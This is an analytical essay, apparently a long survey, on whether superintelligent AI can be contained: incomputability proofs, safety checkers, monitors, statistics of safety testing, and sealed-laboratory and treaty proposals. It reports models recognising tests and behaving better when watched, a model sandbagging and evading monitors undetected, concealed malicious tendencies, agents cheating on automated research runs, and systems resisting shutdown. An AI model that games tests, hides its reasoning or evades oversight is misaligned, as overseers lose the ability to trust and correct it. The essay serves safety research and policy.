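They do not define harm itself. Their function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D is harmful to humans and FALSE if it is not. The proof needs only one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time:

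1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans().
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because that computation is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
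5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so no such Harm function exists.

If T is the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, a perfect harm-checker would also settle the conjecture.

The proof establishes that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues conclude that containment is incomputable, because their definition requires a strategy that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. In the abstract of the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract uses the more accurate phrase "total containment", but the title is unchanged. In the later version, they also accept that approximate methods might reduce the error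 rate to an arbitrarily small amount above zero.

The definition of a superintelligent machine does not require intelligence. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, so the theorem applies to everyday software too. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, confident that none will start a nuclear war. They sensibly doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict, but this doubt does not come from the halting problem.

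Their second result is that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. It uses Rice's theorem, which they describe as ruling out a general method for deciding any property that some programs have and others lack. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem covers only what a program computes. For example, some programs have fewer than 100 lines of code and others don't, but a computer can easily check whether a program does.

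Superintelligence does not fit Rice's theorem neatly, because the theorem concerns what a program computes, not how fast, and two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other a thousand years. Even so, no algorithm can decide whether any given program is superintelligent, since someone could write a program that runs an arbitrary computation and behaves superintelligently only if the computation finishes. In practice, though, people would be examining one system, and they could recognise great ability by setting it hard problems and checking the answers, although this would be harder if the system hid its abilities.

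### Proving that one program is safe

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objected that the theorem does not establish the claim in the paper's title. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications.

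Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. This answer has become harder to rely on since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write code and submit it to be run. An owner could forbid that, but the agent would become much less useful. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice and that their unintended consequences could pose great risks.

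*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI so that it can be proved safe, by starting with components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. It also requires the system always to finish. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed number of calculations on an input of fixed size, so someone could in principle test it on every possible input.

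Testing every possible input would take too long. An input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of plain text, has roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possible values, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The filter works regardless of how the network reaches its answers, but someone has to define precisely which outputs are acceptable, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

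Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system, but objects that a system may not stay safe if it rewrites itself. Under some assumptions about how systems rewrite themselves, he proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety.

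This argument repeats the step that CSER criticised. A problem with no general solution can still have many solvable cases. Suppose that an AI can rewrite its planning software but not the separate filter that limits its outputs. Without predicting any of the AI's plans, engineers might prove that the filter survives every rewrite. The owner would give up some of the system's freedom to improve itself, as Gumbau Mezquita would point out, but the system could still be far more capable than any person.

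### A checker that refuses when in doubt

An owner could also use a checker that approves a program only when it can prove that the program is safe. For example, a simple programming language might have only one dangerous instruction, HARM, and not let programs add instructions to themselves. The first checker in the table approves a program only if its code does not contain HARM. The second also approves any program that finishes a test run within 1,000 steps without carrying out HARM.

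| Program | Is it safe? | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 4 and stops | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Carries out HARM if 2 + 2 = 5, then stops | Yes | Rejects | Approves |
| Counts to a million, then carries out HARM if 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Carries out HARM if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture | Nobody knows | Rejects | Rejects |
| Carries out HARM immediately | No | Rejects | Rejects |

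Neither checker ever approves a harmful program. The first approves only one of the three programs known to be safe, and the second approves two. A longer test run would let the second checker approve the program that counts to a million, but no test run would be long enough for the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true, because the search would never end.

Any checker that always reaches a decision and never approves a harmful program must also reject some safe programs. For any such checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, carries out HARM if the checker approves it, and otherwise stops. The checker has to reject this program, which then stops without harming anyone and is therefore safe. The owner could add that program to a list of exceptions, but someone could then write another that runs the updated checker. Pérez-Acle proves that the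 rejected program needs to be only a fixed amount longer than the checker.

He also tested how many safe programs a rule like the first checker's would admit, using very small models of programs. With three possible internal states, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models, or about 1,330 of 1,850. With five states, it admitted only 47.3%. A perfect checker is possible for models this small, so the rule rejected safe models because it is crude, not because of the halting problem. More careful methods settled 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs with one to four instructions, without a mistake.

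Ordinary programs rarely cause the problem that the theorem describes. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, and a test run of 128 steps caught every harmful program among those whose behaviour he could determine. But an AI that knew about the test could write a program that did no harm until step 129. A cautious checker with sound rules does not have this weakness, because it rejects the trick program above.

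Another compromise is to check only whether a program will do harm within a set time. Someone who wants to know whether it will do harm within an hour can run it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The test run must also supply every input the program would receive outside, which nobody could do for a system that responds to the state of the world.

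Software engineers already use some checkers that reject safe programs in order to keep out unsafe ones. The eBPF verifier, for example, lets a small program run in the kernel, the core of an operating system, only if it can prove the program safe. This method works better for small programs written by an AI than for the AI itself. A checker can recognise HARM because it is a single instruction, but nobody has defined harm to humans precisely enough for a checker to apply the definition to a large neural network. For now, a cautious checker would have to reject every such network, so none could be released.

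### Isolation that does not need prediction

If nothing can get out of a sealed room, people outside are equally safe whether the program running inside stops, runs forever or attempts something harmful, so no one needs to predict what it will do. The proof in Alfonseca and colleagues relies on the same idea when it assumes that the program T cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation.

A permanently sealed machine is not "containable" as Alfonseca and colleagues define the term, because the control strategy has to let the machine act whenever it would do no harm. They begin their discussion with a perfectly sealed superintelligence and consider whether experts could verify that it was safe to release. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect general rule for deciding when to let a system act, but not keeping the system sealed forever. The researchers point out that permanent sealing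 would deprive people of the system's benefits.

The theorem also does not show that a particular room is sealed. Engineers have to inspect each building for weak locks and overlooked connections. They may fail, especially if the system inside is better at finding flaws than they are, but the halting problem does not make failure inevitable.

A middle option between complete isolation and full release is a monitor that blocks forbidden operations when a program attempts them. Pérez-Acle notes that a monitor avoids the theorem because it changes what the program can do instead of predicting what it will do. A monitor works well for blocking an order to open a valve, but it cannot stop a sabotaged chip design that leaves through a permitted channel. Someone still has to check the design for sabotage, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they can detect it.

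### Theorems and analogies with theorems

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much wider claim. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that humanity cannot both stay safely in control of a superior intelligence and benefit from it. He aims to show that this is mathematically impossible, not just something nobody yet knows how to do. However, much of his support consists of other writers' quoted opinions.

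Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest problem would also solve the easier ones. But even if nobody can control that system, people might still be able to control one that is sealed off and cannot rewrite itself. He grants that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, so the disagreement is over the very large range of systems between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

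He also holds that partial safety does not count when humanity's existence is at stake. If only a 100% guarantee is acceptable, the lack of a perfect checker is a serious problem for control. But this standard treats a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster the same as a one-in-two chance, even though the difference would matter to anyone choosing between two containers.

Yampolskiy illustrates his main dilemma with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over when it is safe, or drive to a rest stop because it infers the passenger needs one. At the far extreme, it might take the passenger to a gym without being told to. He argues that people who keep control can give dangerous orders, while people who hand control to the AI lose it. The dilemma is real, but it is not a theorem, and a car that pulls over when it is safe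 preserves a good deal of both safety and control.

One of his quotations is labeled a "theorem". It is the claim that nobody can control all advanced AI, because someone could take a safe system, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. Whether that happens depends on who can access the system's files and whether anyone can stop the files from spreading. Those are questions about security and law, so the argument is not mathematical, despite its label.

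In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She gives five reasons why this is impossible, and they are of very different kinds.

| Claimed limit | What supports it | How far the support goes |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The order "Disobey this order", which she compares to Gödel's unprovable statements | An analogy |
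| Indeterminacy | The difficulty of writing morality down as rules | A philosophical argument about defining good conduct |
| Incorrigibility | Models of AI systems that ignore or get around shutdown | Results about particular designs |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | A theorem that she applies too widely |
| Incomputability | The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues | A theorem about one checker for all programs |

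Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. "Disobey this order" resembles such a statement because it refers to itself, but the theorem does not apply to orders. An AI that cannot obey this one can still obey others, and a computer in a sealed room stays there whatever orders it receives.

Haider presents a proof based on Löb's theorem. Let S be a formal system that can do arithmetic, and let A be the claim that an AI is safe. According to the theorem, S can prove A if it can prove the statement "if S proves A, then A is true". Haider argues that an AI verifying itself has to prove this statement first. It would then prove itself safe even if it were dangerous, which she considers a contradiction.

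This argument has two gaps. An AI could prove A directly from its own code, without first proving that its proofs are reliable. And if S proved a false claim, S would be unreliable but not necessarily inconsistent. Löb's theorem does prevent a consistent system from proving in advance that everything it proves is true. So in Haider's example of an AI that designs a more powerful successor, the first AI cannot approve the second simply on the grounds that both use the same sound reasoning. But the theorem does not stop engineers from proving a specific claim about either system, such as that its controller never opens a certain valve.

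In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They propose letting many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. In ten staged debates, open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones when some participants argued against the emerging consensus. The debates measured how easily models change their stated opinions, so they are weak evidence that a mixture of agents would stop a dangerous one.

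Haider's practical advice is more moderate than her title. She recommends accepting a small error rate and spending resources on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour, by monitoring the system while it runs and having people who can intervene. She also recommends containment mechanisms, as long as nobody expects them to be perfect.

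## What can be learned about a system from outside

Keeping a system restricted in order to study it is expensive, because people pay to build it and then give up nearly all the use they could make of it. The knowledge they gain justifies the expense only if it still holds when they later use the system more freely or build a stronger one.

Researchers studying the sealed chip-designing model might want to know what it can do, such as whether it could hide a flaw that standard inspections miss. They might also want to know what it tends to do, such as whether it would put that flaw in an ordinary customer's chip. Or they might try to explain its internal workings, to learn why it chose one design over another.

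Rost points out that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If a model fails a hundred times, the researchers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have held back. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) likewise treats a harmful output that testers can reproduce as strong evidence of ability, and the absence of harmful outputs in testing as almost no evidence that every method of eliciting them would fail.

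Tendencies are harder to study because they are rates that vary with circumstances. A good explanation of how the model works would help most, because researchers could use it to predict behavior in untested situations. So far, they can explain only parts of what happens inside a large model.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the researchers request 3,000 chip designs, inspect every one thoroughly and find no sabotage. If the model sabotages a share p of its designs, and each design is an independent trial, the chance of n clean designs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

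(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model produces 3,000 designs and none is sabotaged, the 95% upper bound on its sabotage rate is about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A model with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often people will use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At 1 in 1,000, a small research group that makes 50 requests a day should expect a failure about every 20 days. A public service that handles 10 million requests a day should expect 10,000 failures a day. The same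 test results could therefore justify further restricted study but not general release.

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, even the small group needs far more evidence. To keep the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 uses below about 1%, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that bound takes 300,000 tests without a failure, or 300 for every later use.

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. For example, a regulator might think a model is equally likely to fail at some rate or at half that rate. The regulator then sees 520 clean answers, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Kaur's results, converted into probabilities, are as follows.

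| Higher rate | Lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

Clean tests are very informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. When the higher of the two rates is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds that it is the true rate. Kaur concludes that in such cases people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

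A more skilled search can help. Kaur imagines a procedure that elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One attempt that elicits no harm provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the procedure would be worthless if it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the test prompts most likely to produce a behaviour to estimate how it might appear at larger scale. Such a forecast still depends on test prompts that resemble what users will ask.

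### When the tests differ from later use

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 requests are 100 requests in 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the researchers have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3 in 100.

The bound also covers only the kinds of request that the researchers tried. Suppose they tested only requests for phone chips, and 1% of later customers want chips for pacemakers. The researchers can't rule out that the model fails on every pacemaker chip, so the upper bound on its failure rate across all requests rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

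Containment widens the gap between the conditions in which a model is tested and those in which it is used. A sealed model has no live factory data, no customers and perhaps no memory from one session to the next. These restrictions make the study safer, but people would remove some of them before putting the model to real use. Researchers could copy real requests into their tests, but a system that has never left containment has not yet received any.

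### Safe tests and informative tests

The bound's remaining assumption is that a system behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen (who co-designed the boxed agent BoMAI), Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that researchers cannot safely check this for long-term planning agents. These agents are designed to prefer whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period.

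*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would try to escape human control without giving it the opportunity. Testers who offer a real opportunity will learn what the system does, but they may lose control of it. A staged opportunity avoids that risk, but testers learn something from it only if the system believes it is real. A system that recognises the test and wants its freedom has reason to behave well until someone releases it.

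Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system would escape if it could, and the system then passes one staged test. If a dangerous system would never recognise the test, the chance falls to zero. If it would recognise the test nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 9.1%, and if it would always recognise the test, the chance stays at 10%.

In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said he expected staged tests to work for a while and then fail on the first system that recognised them as tests. Researchers could spend years publishing evidence that a method works on the most advanced agents of the time, but he thinks all of that work would be irrelevant to agents that can recognise a test. He and his co-authors therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to control the resources needed to build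 them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that such an agent was safe.

The dilemma is sound, but it applies only to questions about what a system would do with an opportunity too dangerous to offer. Researchers can safely give a model real opportunities for minor misconduct, such as claiming to have run a check it skipped. They learn something useful if it cheats, but a model that never cheats might be honest or might be waiting for a more valuable opportunity. Good conduct in small matters is therefore weak evidence about conduct in large ones.

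How often a system recognises a test also matters. Cohen reasons mainly about agents that either always recognise a test or never do, while current models recognise some tests and miss others.

### How well current models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute to measure how well 12 AI models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

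These scores show what a model can do when asked directly. In the middle of a task, it might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it and carry on as before. Li and colleagues also chose the questions that brought out each model's best performance. That is sensible for a cautious estimate, but the scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted.

Every judge in Li and colleagues' study rated conversations written by one model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have had no effect. Li and colleagues correct for this because it can change which model appears best at recognising tests.

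Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested, even when nobody intends this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced such awareness in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The two results come from different models and tests, so the levels are hard to compare. Both sets of figures could be too low, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

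There is evidence that awareness of being tested also changes how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which researchers altered a model's reasoning about its situation. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed this reasoning, and less often when they inserted the thought that it was being tested. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore depended on recognising that it was being tested.

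The 3/n bound can allow for this. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other tests reveal anything, so the bound on failures in use becomes

p ≤ 3 / [n × (1 − a)]

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if a = 0, 1 in 500 if a = 0.5, and 1 in 100 if a = 0.9. If a = 1, there is no bound, however many tests the researchers run. The scores from Li and colleagues can't be used as values of a, because they compare pairs of records and do not give the share of tests that a model would notice on its own. Kaur adds that if a model adopts one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, extra tests mostly provide more information about that policy.

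Awareness that it is being tested can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes "this looks like a test" there, its overseers have a reason to discount its good behaviour. They can also check the chain of thought for signs of deception that do not appear in the final answer. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

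OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the model's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

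Because OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, these results are evidence about its ability but provide little evidence about its inclinations. Monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody pushed the model to hide anything. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The lower count could reflect better conduct, but a monitor may also miss more misbehaviour when the reasoning contains fewer clues. This is less of a problem for monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

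Part of the loss of readable reasoning may come from design choices that developers could reverse. Astra uses a design called looped Transformers, which processes information repeatedly inside the model. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could read none of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard could help because nobody has shown that this kind of reasoning, though opaque, is incomprehensible. A developer could accept a slower or weaker model to keep a readable record of its reasoning.

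### Looking for what a model leaves unwritten

Researchers with full access to a model can also examine the numbers that pass through it, so they do not have to rely on what it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens. For each of the layers through which a language model processes text, the method estimates how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its chance of producing each word, then or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts to capture what an internal pattern generally disposes the model to say. Applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use, whether or not it uses them.

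When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" although the model had not mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed those internal patterns, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. In one that was disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

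This is a promising way around the testing dilemma. If researchers can detect that a model has recognised a test, they can discount the result, and if they can remove the recognition, they can see what the model does without it. They can do both inside a container, where the model has no real opportunity to escape. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the method on an open model, so the method does not depend on Anthropic's systems.

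When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens identifies, the model could still speak fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This suggests that an elaborate plan would probably leave traces in those patterns. Simpler misconduct might not, because most of the model's processing takes place outside them.

Gurnee and colleagues expect the lens to capture the underlying structure only approximately. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A list without suspicious words therefore doesn't prove that the model has good intentions. It is also easier to see that "secretly" matters in a model deliberately trained to deceive than to find the one revealing word among thousands of ordinary readings.

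For a superintelligence, the lens's limited vocabulary could be a bigger problem than its noise. The lens translates a model's internal state into existing human words. This can make opaque reasoning more readable, but a concept with no human equivalent would appear at best as a group of loosely related words. Researchers might see that the chip model's reasoning involved a concept related to heat and timing, but have no idea what the concept was.

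### Whether findings on weaker models carry over

The safest way to prepare for a powerful system would be to learn as much as possible from weaker ones. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports some of the best evidence that such findings can transfer. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again.

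The agents reduced all ten failures. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed, so a rise from 50% to 90% would close 80% of it. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting a flawed measure of success). The models also improved on all ten tests that the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

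The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

The original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest model in the test of transfer had 14 billion. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 70 times larger than that. Chen and colleagues went further in an early experiment, in which an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model's scores came close to those of the released model, but they measured only ten failures.

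Chen and colleagues chose problems that automatic tests could score, partly because mistakes would be easier to catch, but they still had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. For research without such tests, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents under pressure to produce convincing work will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that several agents may make the same mistake because they share training data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who looked through hundreds of technical records often formed false impressions of what the agents had done.

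Other findings have quickly become outdated. In March, Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that 13 models could not reliably control their written reasoning, even when OpenAI's researchers gave them simple instructions, such as avoiding certain words. The result suggested that reading a model's reasoning would remain a workable safeguard. By September, according to Forkast, the measured rate of such control was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March finding may have been correct about the models OpenAI tested, but anyone who relied on it for Astra would have been misled.

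*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, links a model's ability to detect tests to its family and type of training as well as its size. A small model could therefore be a worse subject for testing than a larger one if its training made it better at detecting tests.

Findings are most likely to carry over to stronger models when they do not depend on the model's failure to notice something. A mathematical proof that checks out is valid whichever model wrote it. A training method that reduces deception in small models may also work in larger ones, though researchers have to confirm this each time. A staged test that fooled last year's model gives much less reason for confidence about this year's. Studying the powerful system itself avoids the need to extrapolate from weaker models, but researchers would have to repeat many of their tests whenever someone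 retrained it or gave it new tools.

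## Proposals for sealed research institutions

Studying a powerful system in isolation for years would require a permanent institution with a secure building, a trained staff and some way to stop other people from building the same system in the open. Sealing one laboratory does little good if a rival connects a similar system to the internet. Proposals for such an institution therefore tend to include a worldwide ban on doing the same work elsewhere, though other writers want only the ban.

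### The Island and MAGIC

In an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, proposed an early version, which he called the Island, for the most powerful systems. It would be illegal to build "God-like" AI anywhere except inside a highly secure, air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks), and nobody could sell a system off the Island until it was provably safe. Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run without a profit motive. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his broader advice to AI companies to invest more in alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight.

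CERN shows how countries can share a laboratory, but not how they could enforce a monopoly. It does not need to forbid rival colliders, because hardly anyone could afford to build one or make money from it. AI companies, however, can afford to build advanced AI and expect to make a lot of money from it.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea in more detail. A treaty would create one international facility, and only its staff could train AI models using more than a set amount of computation. Member governments would forbid such training elsewhere, at first by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse it. Later they would also track specialised AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans, would remain legal.

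The facility would keep its computers off the internet, behind guards, cameras and biometric locks. Scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and would be barred from similar AI jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with the United States and China.

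Proponents of sealed research institutions cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. But Soviet spies were passing on details of the bomb's design before the war ended, so the project also shows that a determined government can get information out of a very secure site.

MAGIC would increase the capability of its systems in stages:

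1. Researchers experiment with models at the level of GPT-4, among the largest in 2023, and look for designs that are easier to interpret and limit.
2. They build models that are as capable as existing ones and provably safe.
3. If that works, they slowly build more capable models.
4. If they cannot prove a model safe, they stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The facility would check that these posed no safety risk and then share them with all member states. General-purpose systems would come later, and members could eventually use those that passed the check to automate much of the economy.

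How temporary this would be depends on what counts as proof of safety. Without a precise definition of harm, nobody can prove that a model is safe, even one at the level of GPT-4. If the facility applied its rule literally, it might never get past the second stage, and MAGIC would in effect be a ban, even though it includes a laboratory. If it accepted favourable test results instead, it would face the same problems as any tester, since tests can miss rare failures and models may recognise that they are being tested. The plan does not specify which standard would apply.

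*Taking control* (2023) presents much the same institution, but adds regular tests for security weaknesses and says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of the most dangerous systems. The idea of increasing capability in stages has also spread to AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Unlike MAGIC, this kind of agreement could leave several companies building advanced AI.

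Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. Yet the moratorium is the harder part of the proposal. Governments already know how to build a guarded site with no internet connection, but they have never stopped companies worldwide from doing profitable research that needs only computers and electricity.

A single country could build the laboratory without waiting for a treaty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* recommends air-gapped data centres where researchers would push large models to their limits to learn how they fail. It suggests that the United States start with domestic rules and later extend them internationally, as happened with nuclear energy after the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946. That precedent is discouraging for MAGIC, though. The 1946 report proposed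 international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States put to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects facilities that countries still own.

### Banning the system instead of sealing it

Aguirre would close what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence. He wants governments to measure the computation used to train and run AI and to set hard caps on it, with the help of security features built into chips. Developers of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy would be strictly liable for any harm. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them. Companies could still make "Tool AI", which may be very capable but lacks at least one of the three properties.

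Some of these properties are easier to limit than others. A cap on computation mainly restricts intelligence, but people can often make a model more autonomous by adding ordinary software that lets it plan and act. Aguirre's additional cap on the computation used to run AI helps limit autonomy, because an agent that works alone for days uses more computation than a chatbot that answers one question.

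He does not rule out more powerful systems forever, since people might choose to build them once they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Until then, they would have to learn from weaker systems, and it is difficult to extrapolate from those to stronger ones. MAGIC would let researchers examine a powerful system directly, but someone would have to build it first. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether the evidence from studying such a system is worth the risk of creating it.

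Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also prevent the system from existing. They wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

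| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approved methods, after American and Chinese inspectors on site agree in writing |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

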